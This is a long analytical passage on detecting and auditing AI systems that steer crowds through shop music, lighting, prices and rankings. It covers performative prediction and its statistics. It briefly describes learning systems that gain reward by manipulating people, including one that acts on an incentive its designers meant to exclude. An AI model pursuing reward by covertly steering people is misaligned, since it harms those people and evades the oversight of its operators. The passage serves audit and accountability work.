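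The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. A chain that rotated its systems between branches therefore could not be sure of removing the problem.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can steer people unintentionally even when its only job is to forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's main example, a bank decides that a borrower is risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives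 the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest.

Perdomo and colleagues measure a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is the error on one case Z, and D(θ) describes how people behave once the model is in use. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both its forecasts of people's behavior and how they behave.

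In a version of their example moved to a music website, the site displays a forecast of the share of visitors who will choose song A over song B. If the forecast is 50%, 70% choose A. Each 10-point increase in the forecast above 50% leads another 2% of visitors to choose A.

| What the site does | Forecast for A | Visitors who choose A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the original share | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
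| Updates until forecast and behaviour agree | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Picks whichever forecast gives the smallest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The middle row is performatively stable, which means that retraining the model on the behaviour it produces would leave it unchanged. The bottom row is performatively optimal because it has the lowest error of any forecast. Although nobody told the site to promote A, its inflated forecast pushes more visitors towards A, which lowers the error because a crowd that mostly makes the same choice is easier to predict.

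Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the error measure is well behaved and people's behaviour doesn't change too sharply when the model changes, but it can fail to settle if either condition is missing.

Later work shows that accurate forecasts don't rule out steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no feasible test can tell apart from what happens. In the table, the site with the 75% forecast looks perfectly accurate although it has changed the choices of 5% of visitors. Such results may be common, since *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms ends up at stable points.

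Most of this theory assumes that people change only in response to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend it to settings that also change for other reasons, as a shop does at Christmas. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) raises a related problem for chatbots, whose answers influence what users ask next. A test with a fixed list of questions therefore misses part of the chatbot's effect.

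### How much power does an operator have?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far an operator could change people if it tried. Performative power is the largest average change per person that any of the operator's available actions could cause:

P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all people u

In this formula, z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the operator took action f, and "dist" is the size of the difference between the two. Increases and decreases don't cancel out. If new music made half the customers spend £1 more and the other half £1 less, total sales would stay the same, but the shop's performative power would be at least £1 per customer.

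Hardt and colleagues also distinguish learning from steering. An operator that learns fits its system to past data and treats people's behaviour as given, while one that steers chooses actions for the behaviour they will produce, often using randomised experiments. They prove that steering gains little over learning when performative power is low. By this definition, a closed-loop system in a shop steers from its first day, because it experiments on customers and keeps what works. But if music changes sales by no more than about 5%, the system's power over total spending is modest.

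Online rankings can have a far larger effect than any credible effect of music or scent. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random for more than 80 volunteers over five months, covering about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and by 66% on pages where advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above it. The experiment involved few people and changed one person's results at a time.

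In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, power is greatest for a monopoly that can treat each person differently, and competition reduces it. Two firms with identical services can end up with no power, because anyone who dislikes what one does can switch to the other. This suggests that a railway station has more power over its passengers than a café on a busy street has over its customers. But the model assumes that people understand how the firm's system treats them and respond in their own interest, whereas a customer who doesn't realise that the café's music affects them has no reason to try the one next door.

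*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose opinion drifts towards the content a platform keeps recommending, and drifts back if the person gradually uses the platform less. Using the platform less has a similar limitation as a defence, since it protects only people who notice the drift and are free to leave.

Small shifts in people's preferences can also add up to a large one, so *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the total shift over time as well as the size of each shift. Both are measured against what would have happened under a baseline system. In a retail chain, holdout shops could provide the baseline.

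### AI glasses and shared places

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a closed loop around one person wearing AI glasses. The system influences the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats until it achieves a sponsor's goal. In one scenario, the glasses add a realistic but imaginary couple to a café. The system monitors the wearer's face, gaze and pupils while the couple talk about their new car, and changes their conversation when the wearer's attention fades.

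Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which makes persuasion look easier than it is. A thermostat's designer already knows that heating warms a room, but the glasses would have to learn what makes a particular person more likely to buy a car. Rosenberg argues from engineering principles and reports no experiment measuring how well such a loop persuades anyone.

Some of his examples closely resemble atmospherics. The glasses might make one aisle of a shop look brighter to lead a customer towards expensive products. Another customer in the same aisle could see something different, so the influence is targeted, even though it works by changing the surroundings.

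Changing a shared place is a weaker way to influence people than changing what each person sees or hears through smart glasses. If lively music makes half the customers spend 4% more and the other half 4% less, a shop that plays it to everyone gains nothing. Glasses that played it only to the first half would raise total spending by 2%. Glasses can also test many changes on the same person in an hour and record each reaction, whereas a shop usually records only what the crowd bought.

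But people can take glasses off or never buy them, whereas everyone who enters a station is exposed to its lighting, including children and people who have refused all personal tracking. Rosenberg's main proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents adapt to a user in order to persuade them. That wording might not cover a shop whose system checks total sales once a week and never identifies a customer.

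One advantage of a shared setting is that the people in it can talk about what they all experience, as friends in a shop can talk about the music. Two people wearing glasses that alter what they see may not know that the shop looks different to each of them.

### What operators had installed by late 2026

Companies now advertise every part of a closed loop, but there is little public evidence that any operator runs a complete loop in a shared place, or that such a loop works better than a good fixed design.

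Mood Media, which supplies shops with music, screens and scent, advertises "adaptive environments" in which AI changes music and displays to suit the context. The controls it lists are changes at set times of day, local overrides for events, and changes that staff trigger. None of these requires measuring how customers react. The company also says brands can make adjustments "based on data on what is and isn't working", which would use past results to guide later changes, but it does not explain how the system determines what is working.

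The IT company TCS describes a system in which AI agents would choose what to show on a shop's screens, measure the results, and learn from each campaign. The company says this can "subtly shape shopper purchase decisions", but it gives no measured results. It calls the method "priming", the name of a research field whose main findings have mostly failed to replicate. Showing umbrellas on a rainy day could still work, since it doesn't depend on that research. Much of the system would be personalised, for example by using the contents of a customer's basket.

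The in-store audio company Qsic launched a planning tool, Playbook, in August 2026. *QSIC launches Playbook for store-level campaign planning* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tool uses past sales to forecast the results of advertising campaigns and recommend the shops with the best expected return. This is learning from past data in Hardt and colleagues' sense, unless the company also experiments. Playbook isn't ambient influence, because it plans adverts, which address customers, but the same sales data could be used to choose music.

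A shop in China seems to have come closer to a system that learns. According to the thesis *Can Music and Artificial Intelligence Influence Customer Behavior In-Store?*, it used AI in 2021 to change its music in response to customers' facial expressions. That would give the system a sensor and a setting to adjust, but the loop is complete only if the system also learns which music improves the expressions. The example doesn't show that the music changed what customers did.

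Theme parks and museums are moving towards tailoring attractions to individual visitors. In blooloop's *When the environment becomes intelligent* (2026), Maris Ensing, the founder of an audiovisual company, describes attractions that recognise visitors, remember their choices and adapt the sound, lighting and projections. Ensing says the company already does much of this routinely. Light or sound that changes for one visitor also reaches everyone nearby, so a system designed for individuals can still produce ambient influence.

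AI systems have also begun to run whole shops. Andon Labs, an AI company, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an AI agent called Luna design and run it, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. In April 2026 the shop had no price tags, a seemingly random range of goods and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money in September.

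An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, also without making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the AI often costs as much as the day's revenue or more.

These businesses show that an AI agent can control a shop's surroundings, but they are too small for the agent to learn much about subtle effects. Even with ten purchases a day, varying in size as much as those in the invented café, Mona would need to alternate playlists for more than a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in sales, and for more than a century to have the same chance of detecting a 1% difference.

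A system that steers people's routes could learn much faster. The Moving Light installation in Eindhoven already had most of a feedback loop in 2017, but it chose its arrows at random rather than favouring the ones that worked. Making it favour them would have been a small software change, and visitors would have seen the same arrows.

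## How could outsiders detect such steering?

Customers, journalists and researchers who suspect a shop of steering its crowd have as little evidence as the visitors to Moving Light had. Nobody receives a message they could save and compare with someone else's. Everyone in the shop hears the same music, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. The likely effects are also much smaller than the normal variation in trade.

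Outsiders will usually do better to look for the system that controls the surroundings than to look for its effect on people.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose an investigator compares sales under two kinds of music, using equal numbers of site-weeks (one site observed for one week) for each. The minimum detectable effect (the smallest true difference that the comparison would usually find) is again about 2.8 standard errors, which here means:

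Minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × noise × √(2/n)

"Noise" is the standard deviation of weekly sales, and n is the number of site-weeks in each group. Multiplying the noise by √(2/n) gives the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The 2.8 is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84, which raises the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%.

The table assumes that weekly sales have a noise of 10% and that every site-week is independent of the others.

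| Who is looking | Sites | Weeks | Site-weeks in each group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.6% |
| Outsider | 10 | 8 | 40 | 6.3% |

Music probably changes total sales by between zero and about 5%. The operator could measure most effects in that range, but the outsider could not reliably find any of them. Because precision improves only with the square root of the amount of data, the outsider would have to watch the ten sites for about a year and a half to find a 2% effect, and for more than 15 years to match the operator.

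These figures are optimistic for an outsider, who would need to know each site's sales and which music it played. Real trials are also less precise than the formula predicts. The 140-shop music trial had 420 shop-weeks in each group. If the noise were 10% and the weeks were independent, its minimum detectable effect would be 1.9%. But its standard error was 17.1 units, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 48 units a week or more. That is roughly a tenth of a high-traffic shop's turnover and more than a fifth of the turnover of the chain's other shops.

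One reason for the gap is that a shop that sells little in one week usually sells little in the next, so six weeks of sales from the same shop are not six independent measurements. When Krywuczky and colleagues ran a second analysis with 2,100 weekly observations from the same 140 shops, the standard error rose to 21.1, so the extra observations did not make the estimate more precise.

Advertisers struggle with the same problem, even when they can randomise who sees an advert and link it to what each person buys. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to earn 25% might really have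 lost 25% or earned 75%.

The cause is that spending varies enormously from person to person. An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical campaign in which the average person spends $7 with the retailer and the standard deviation is $75. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise spending by $0.35 per person, or 5%. By the formula above, an experiment would need about 720,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably. Nine of the 25 experiments would more likely than not have missed the effect of a campaign that just broke even, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

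An outsider usually cannot randomise anything, and even complete sales records don't make up for that. In *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) used an experiment that set 389,890 random prices in 82 American grocery shops over 35 weeks. They found that the ordinary price changes in typical supermarket records were not enough to recover the true effect of price on sales. Music affects sales much less than price does, so an outsider with a shop's sales records and playlist log would probably find it even harder to measure the effect of music.

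### Looking for the controller

The settings themselves are much easier to measure. A phone can identify a song in seconds, and a system that controls the music determines it completely, whereas the music has only a slight effect on sales. Outsiders can log sound, light, displays or online rankings, along with the number of people present, and test whether the settings follow the crowd. A simple version of the test is:

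Setting now = a + b × crowd a few minutes ago + c × time + d × weather + error

"Time" covers the hour, weekday and season. If b is clearly different from zero, the setting follows the crowd in a way that a timetable or the weather doesn't explain. The equation uses the earlier crowd because the present one may already be reacting to the setting.

Logging a slowly changing signal more often adds less information than one might expect. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated pairs of unrelated signals that drifted slowly, as the number of people in a shop does. With a million readings of each signal, chance correlations were typically 23 times as large as with a million independent readings. An investigator who records a shop every second for one afternoon could therefore find a strong correlation between its music and the number of people in it even if the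 two are unrelated.

Volunteers could avoid this by creating the crowd themselves. Suppose 15 of them enter a small shop during half-hours chosen by coin toss, and one person logs whether the music is fast. If it is normally fast about half the time, the noise in this yes-or-no measurement is 50 percentage points. By the same formula, they would need about 100 half-hours with the volunteers and 100 without to reliably detect a rise in fast music from 50% to 70% of the time. That is 100 hours of observation. Because the half-hours are chosen by coin toss, the weather or the time of day could explain the result only by chance.

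A system that learns should also leave traces that a simple reactive system does not. It has to try alternatives, so similar branches may play different music at the same hour for no obvious reason. As it learns, the branches should converge on whatever works, until a new season or crowd makes it experiment again. The most telling trace is a setting that becomes more common after customers respond well to it.

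People can produce some of these patterns too. In the 140-shop trial, staff at half the shops could choose among three playlists of the assigned tempo. An outsider comparing those shops would have heard different music at the same hour simply because the staff chose differently.

A lack of correlation doesn't clear an operator either, which is Kennaway's main point. A good controller holds something steady, and a quantity that barely changes can't correlate with much. If a system changed the music to keep 50 people in a shop and succeeded, the number of people would stay near 50 whatever was playing, while the music would follow the number of people arriving from the street. In Kennaway's simplest simulation, the controller's action had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance it was cancelling. Music is far too weak to control a crowd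 this tightly, but gates, barriers or room temperature might come closer. Investigators should therefore also log outside events, such as train arrivals.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists have already used public records to find hidden controllers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) tried to identify which German petrol stations had begun using pricing software without disclosing it. A petrol price is a shared setting because every driver sees the same sign, although it also changes what people pay. Since 2013, stations have had to report price changes to a government unit in real time, so the researchers had detailed nationwide prices from 2016 to 2018.

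Researchers tracked three habits of petrol stations: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each habit, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classified a station as a user of pricing software if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test.

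Some of those stations may be false alarms. If each habit's sharpest change came in a random week of the three years, two of the three changes would fall within four weeks of each other at about 15% of stations. The timing is better evidence. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, just as the software became widely available, while coincidences would have been spread over the whole period.

Outsiders could also have detected the software before its effect. In the published version, Assad and colleagues (2024) report that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations used the software. According to the draft, margins began to rise about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted it, so an investigator who looked only at margins in the first few months would have concluded that nothing had happened.

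### False alarms

The test for settings that follow the crowd also gives a positive result for a thermostat, which turns up the cooling when people warm a room. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) describes how modern building controllers measure temperature, carbon dioxide and occupancy, and adjust valves and equipment in response. A sound system that gets louder as a shop gets noisier would test positive too.

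False alarms matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose 10 shops in 1,000 steer their customers, and a test detects eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 58 shops, and only eight of those would be steering customers. The real share could be much lower, because shops with a thermostat or automatic volume control would test positive far more than 5% of the time.

Signs that a system is learning don't prove that it is steering people. The simulated air-conditioning system that learned from shoppers' votes would experiment and converge, but its goals were comfort and lower energy use. Even a building controller that doesn't learn on site can look as if it does. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* describes an emerging practice in which engineers test a controller in simulation, install it in stages, watch it closely and then install a revised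 version. Outsiders would see unexplained differences between sites, followed by convergence.

Investigators therefore have to work out what the system is for. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

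The same idea can help show whether a system is pursuing comfort or sales. The investigator looks for situations in which a setting stops affecting sales but still affects comfort, or the other way round. For example, a department store might open its doors half an hour before its tills. A system that pursues comfort should treat that half-hour like any other with the same crowd and temperature. A learning system that counts only immediate sales gains nothing then from playing the music that usually raises sales most, so it should stop favouring that music if it takes account of the time. The table gives this case and two others.

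| Situation | What a comfort system should do | What a sales system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tills are closed | Carry on as usual | Stop favouring its best-selling settings |
| The shop fills up but stays cool and quiet | Change little | Change if another setting sells more to a crowd |
| A setting sells more but makes customers uncomfortable | Drop it | Keep it |

In a public place, the operator may want compliance rather than sales. Station lights that brighten when people gather could be meant to keep people safe or to make them move on. An investigator could compare how the lights respond to a group walking through and to an equally large group sitting down. Safety lighting should brighten about equally for both groups, while lighting meant to clear the station should brighten mainly for the group that stays.

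These comparisons can miss real steering. Kenton and colleagues note that most systems trained by reinforcement learning stop adapting once training ends. A chain could train a system to raise sales in a hundred shops and install a frozen copy everywhere else. The copy would use settings chosen because they raised sales, but it would not adapt if they stopped doing so in the new shops. Settings that make customers comfortable also often raise sales, because comfortable customers stay longer. When that happens, outsiders can't tell from their logs which goal the operator chose, and someone would need to see the system's records or switch it off for a while.

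### Audits of websites and apps

Outsiders recently exposed a hidden experiment at Instacart, a large American grocery delivery service. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers, together with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, checked Instacart's prices in September 2025. In five tests, people put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent in usable results.

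About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The total cost of the same basket varied by about 7%. At one shop in Minnesota, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and people in the same group saw identical prices for every item. Occasional errors or delays in updating prices are unlikely to produce such neat groups.

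The volunteers were not representative of American shoppers, but that hardly matters for showing that different people saw different prices. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, income, gender or race. This is consistent with what Instacart said, that it assigned customers to price tests at random and did not use personal data. Fortune (2025) reported on 22 December that the company was ending the programme.

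Instacart claimed that its pricing software could raise a grocery shop's sales by 1% to 3%. The outsider watching ten sites for eight weeks would probably have missed an effect that small. The volunteers exposed the experiment in a few one-hour sessions because they compared prices rather than sales.

Their method depends on people seeing different things at the same moment. If all 193 people had recorded the music in one shop at the same time, they would have collected 193 copies of the same playlist. An audit of shared surroundings has to compare different branches, or the same branch at different times.

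Other outsiders have found experiments by reading a website's code. *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* examined data from an automated visit to the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016. On 3,306 of them, code from a testing service called Optimizely listed the site's experiments in readable form. There were about 51,471 experiments, including tests of headlines on news sites. Some were actually repairs to broken links, because developers had used the testing tool to change pages quickly. The method worked because Optimizely sent its instructions to every visitor's browser, so a site that ran tests on its own servers could keep them hidden.

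Researchers also audit platforms with automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews several such audits, including one that ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 American election. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) studied YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan using automated browsers on computers inside the country. The researchers used each account only once, so that earlier viewing could not affect later results. They recorded which videos appeared on the homepage, in search results, in autoplay and in the sidebar.

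Most of these audits study personal feeds, but auditors can also use test accounts to check whether a site shows everyone the same list. If the site shows identical new accounts different lists at the same moment, it may be running an experiment. If it shows them all the same list, auditors need only one account to record how the list changes over the following weeks.

A test account can also fail to trigger the behaviour it is meant to reveal. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts and found in a pilot that passively watching political videos did not make TikTok's recommendations noticeably political. Similarly, an investigator who only stands in a shop could miss the steering if the shop's system responds to purchases.

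Results may also go out of date quickly as platforms change. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a paper whose title attributes "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" to earlier TikTok audits. Findings from a single visit to a shop whose system keeps learning would also soon be out of date.

### Has anyone audited a physical place?

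No published outside audit seems to have tested whether a shop, station or public square adjusts its music, light or scent to steer the people in it. The closest precedent is *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2017), for which Arp, Quiring and colleagues recorded audio in 35 shops in two European cities and found tracking beacons in four. These beacons are sounds, too high for most people to hear, that a phone app can use to identify which shop the phone's owner has entered.

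The researchers detected the beacons by looking for unusually strong sound at high frequencies. In a separate test, none of 20 people could reliably note the beacons hidden in video soundtracks, even though they knew the beacons were there. The shop recordings show that outsiders can detect signals in a shop that customers don't notice. But they are not evidence of covert steering, because the beacons identified a location and weren't meant to change what customers did, and customers had to start the app themselves.

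Economists have also studied a setting that grocery shoppers share, the prices displayed on the shelves. Electronic labels let a shop change these prices within moments, and some American lawmakers feared that shops would raise them when demand was high. Jacobs reports in *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing* that researchers analysed five years of prices from one large chain that adopted the labels in 2022 and found no evidence of such increases. Rady News (2025) adds that European shops use the labels to discount food close to its expiry date. The study is reassuring about sudden price rises at that chain, but a slower experiment with small price differences between branches could run without any surge.

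An audit of music in a chain of shops could adapt the Instacart method. Volunteers in 20 branches could record, at the same minute, what was playing, how full the shop was and the weather. They could repeat this several times a day for a few months. They would also need to note whether staff could choose the music and whether the chain was introducing a new sound system. To protect other customers' privacy, they could save song titles instead of recordings.

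Light would be almost as easy to log as music, but scent would be much harder. Ordinary phones can't identify a smell, so volunteers would have to rely on their own sense of smell.

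## What could an auditor with access to the system test?

If the operator grants access, an auditor can read the system's goal in its code instead of guessing it from the music the system plays. The auditor can also study the system's records, switch it off at some sites and retrain it under different conditions. Each of these steps requires more access than the one before.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only choose a system's inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access lets them examine its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers the code, documents, data and internal test results. Much of the paper deals with large AI models, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, but a system that picks playlists may store little more than a table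 of estimated sales for each one. An auditor who can inspect that system may find out within an afternoon what it maximises.

### Reading the goal and the reward

The auditor should start with the operator's stated goal, the reward the program actually calculates, the settings the program controls and the data it receives.

A system's stated goal can differ from its reward. An operator may say that the system makes visits more pleasant, while the code rewards it for takings per hour. A reward can also leave out a condition implied by the goal. The town that wanted a calm square rewarded its system for fewer incidents, but the reward did not require that teenagers be able to stay.

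The auditor should also check what period the reward covers and whether head office copies settings from its best shops to the rest. Such copying can favour effects that no shop's own reward counts, and the documents for a single shop might not mention it.

An auditor can rule out some goals by checking the list of data the system receives. A system can't learn to raise sales if it receives neither sales figures nor anything that rises and falls with them, such as visitor numbers.

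The installed program may not match its documents, which can be out of date. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the actual system. Auditors with this access can also test situations that have never arisen. For example, they can enter the conditions for a full shop with closed tills and see which playlist the system picks, while an outsider would have to wait for that to happen.

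### Replaying the logs

The system's log should record the crowd, the weather, the setting and the results for every hour. The auditor can use the log to estimate how each setting affected sales, comfort and anything else on record, and look at the hours when the best setting for one was not the best for another. If calm music was more comfortable and lively music sold more, and the system nearly always chose lively music, its choices favored sales over comfort.

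Simple averages from the log are misleading, because the system chose the music to suit the situation. Suppose half of a shop's hours are busy and bring in £300 each, and the other half are quiet and bring in £100 each, whatever music is playing. The system plays lively music in 90% of busy hours and 10% of quiet ones, and calm music the rest of the time. Takings then average £280 in hours with lively music and £120 in hours with calm music, although the music has no effect.

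The auditor can correct this if the log also records how likely the system was to make each choice:

Estimated takings with lively music all the time = average over all hours of (takings ÷ probability of lively music), counting hours with calm music as zero

Each of the rare quiet hours with lively music now counts nine times as much as each of the common busy ones, which restores the balance between quiet and busy hours. The estimate is £200 an hour for both lively and calm music.

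Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation because it estimates the results of a rule that nobody has run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies it to deciding when people should step in while an AI agent works. Its experiments randomise the interventions, and the resulting data can show how other rules for intervening would have performed.

A closed-loop system randomises some of its own choices to learn, so its log can be unusually informative. But the operator has to save the probability of each choice, and the system has to keep trying alternatives. If it has played only lively music in busy hours for the past year, that year's log contains no evidence about calm music in those hours. One shop's records are also too noisy to show an effect of 1% or 2%, so the auditor would need records from the whole chain.

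### Switching the system off at random

A switch-off trial measures how much the system changes what people do. Suppose an auditor randomly picks 100 of a chain's 1,000 sites as a holdout and keeps them at neutral settings for eight weeks, while the system runs the other 900. This gives 800 neutral site-weeks and 7,200 steered ones. If weekly sales have a noise of 10% and all weeks are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

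10% × √(1/800 + 1/7,200) = 0.37%

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times this, or about 1%.

But weekly sales at the same site are correlated, as in the 140-shop trial. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such correlation increases the variance of an estimate. If any two weeks at the same site have a correlation of 0.5, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (weeks per site − 1) × correlation = 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5

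The minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of the square root of 4.5, to about 2.2%. Music probably changes total sales by between zero and 5%, so even with a thousand sites, this trial could miss effects in a good part of that range.

Running the trial for longer barely helps, because the data from extra weeks mostly repeats what the auditor already knows about each site. The table compares some alternatives, all assuming a correlation of 0.5.

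| Neutral settings at | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 100 sites for eight weeks | 2.2% |
| 100 sites for a year | 2.1% |
| 500 sites for eight weeks | 1.3% |
| 800 sites for one week each, 100 at a time | 0.7% |

The last design uses no more neutral site-weeks than the first, but it detects effects a third as large. It compares each site with itself, so lasting differences between sites cancel out.

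Rotation works only if the effect stops soon after the auditor switches the system off. Suppose the system raises sales by 2%, and half of the increase comes from customers who return because they enjoyed an earlier visit. Those customers will keep coming during a single neutral week, so the trial will show an effect of about 1%. Other effects take time to appear, as the higher margins at German petrol stations did. An auditor who suspects slow effects should keep some sites neutral for a year or more and accept the lower precision.

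Sites can also affect each other, which is called spillover. Suppose two branches in a town each take £10,000 a week. The system runs in one of them and attracts £200 of custom, all from the other. The steered branch now takes £10,200 and the neutral one £9,800, a difference of 4%, although the chain has gained nothing. Spillover can also hide an effect. If customers get into the habit of buying more at the steered branch and do the same at the neutral one, the difference between the branches will understate the system's effect. The auditor can reduce both problems by switching the system on or off in whole towns at a time, but there are fewer towns than shops, so the trial becomes less precise.

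The choice of neutral settings also matters. The Stockholm restaurants sold about 4% less when they played unselected hits than when they played no music, so a system that only turned the music off would have appeared to raise sales if the holdout played those hits. A better comparison changes only the steering. *CAVEAT* (2026) does this for AI agents that shop on behalf of users. It pairs simulated marketplaces with copies that have the same products and relevant facts but no active steering mechanisms. The agents did much worse in the steered versions. In a real shop, the closest equivalent is to play a random selection from the system's own playlists at the usual volume.

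### Does the system depend on influencing people?

The auditor also needs to know whether the system chooses its settings because of their effect on people. A switch-off trial can't show what the system is for, because a system designed for comfort may raise sales as a side effect, and one designed to raise sales may fail to do so.

Part of this analysis needs only paper. In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from each cause to its effects, and the diagram marks the system's decision and its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on something if it could gain reward by using its decision to influence that thing. They prove that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. In a shop, one such path is:

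Music → how long customers stay → takings

A system that earns reward from takings may therefore have an incentive to control how long customers stay. Such incentives aren't always bad. Air conditioning that learns from shoppers' votes has an incentive to control their comfort, which is its purpose. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the auditor knows what causes what.

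*MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare two training methods. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper's alternative method rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so the learner has no such incentive on later steps.

But a learning method can behave as if it had an incentive its designers meant to exclude. Krueger and colleagues also ran their two-move test with Q-learning, a common method, and without copying any programs. Although the training counted only the current reward, the program gave up the half point 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its last move, most of the rewards it recorded for giving up the half point came right after it had already done so, when rewards were higher. An auditor could run a small test like this on the shop's own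 learning program.

A diagram can also miss an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a news recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it gains no reward by changing readers' opinions. They say the model must predict what readers would have clicked before the recommender influenced them. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary past data already contains people's reactions to earlier recommendations. The recommender therefore still adapts to how readers respond to influence, although the diagram shows no path through their opinions. Similarly, rewarding a shop's system for predicted sales doesn't make it harmless if the predictions come from past sales under different playlists, because the system will still choose the music that made customers buy more.

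Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. This definition suggests a more direct test, in which the auditor cuts the link from music to behaviour and trains the system again. The test requires a simulator, because nobody can stop music from affecting real customers.

The auditor builds two versions of the simulated shop from the logs. In the first, customers respond to the music the system plays, as real customers seem to have done. In the second, they respond to a dummy schedule that is unrelated to the system's choices but has the same mix of playlists, each playing for about as long as usual. Sales in the second version still vary as usual, but the system can't influence them. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses a similar control for small neural networks, replacing their actions with noise that has the same average,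 variance and persistence.

The auditor then trains each version of the system perhaps 20 times. With the link cut, each training run will still favour one playlist by luck, but if 20 playlists are equally good, two runs will favour the same one only about one time in 20. If the runs agree when the link is intact and disagree when it is cut, the system's choices depended on influencing customers. If they agree on the same playlist in both versions, something else explains the choice, such as a lower licence fee.

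Retraining is essential because a frozen copy would play the same music in both versions. It also requires a lot of access. The 2021 framework *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* puts refitting a system with its real training objective at the sixth level of access, just below full white-box access.

An auditor can also cut different links to distinguish a system's end from its means. Suppose music raises sales only by making customers stay longer, and separately affects their comfort. The table shows what should happen to three systems after retraining.

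| Link that the auditor cuts | System rewarded for sales | System rewarded for time in the shop | System rewarded for comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| From music to time in the shop | Loses its preference | Loses its preference | No change |
| From time in the shop to sales | Loses its preference | No change | No change |

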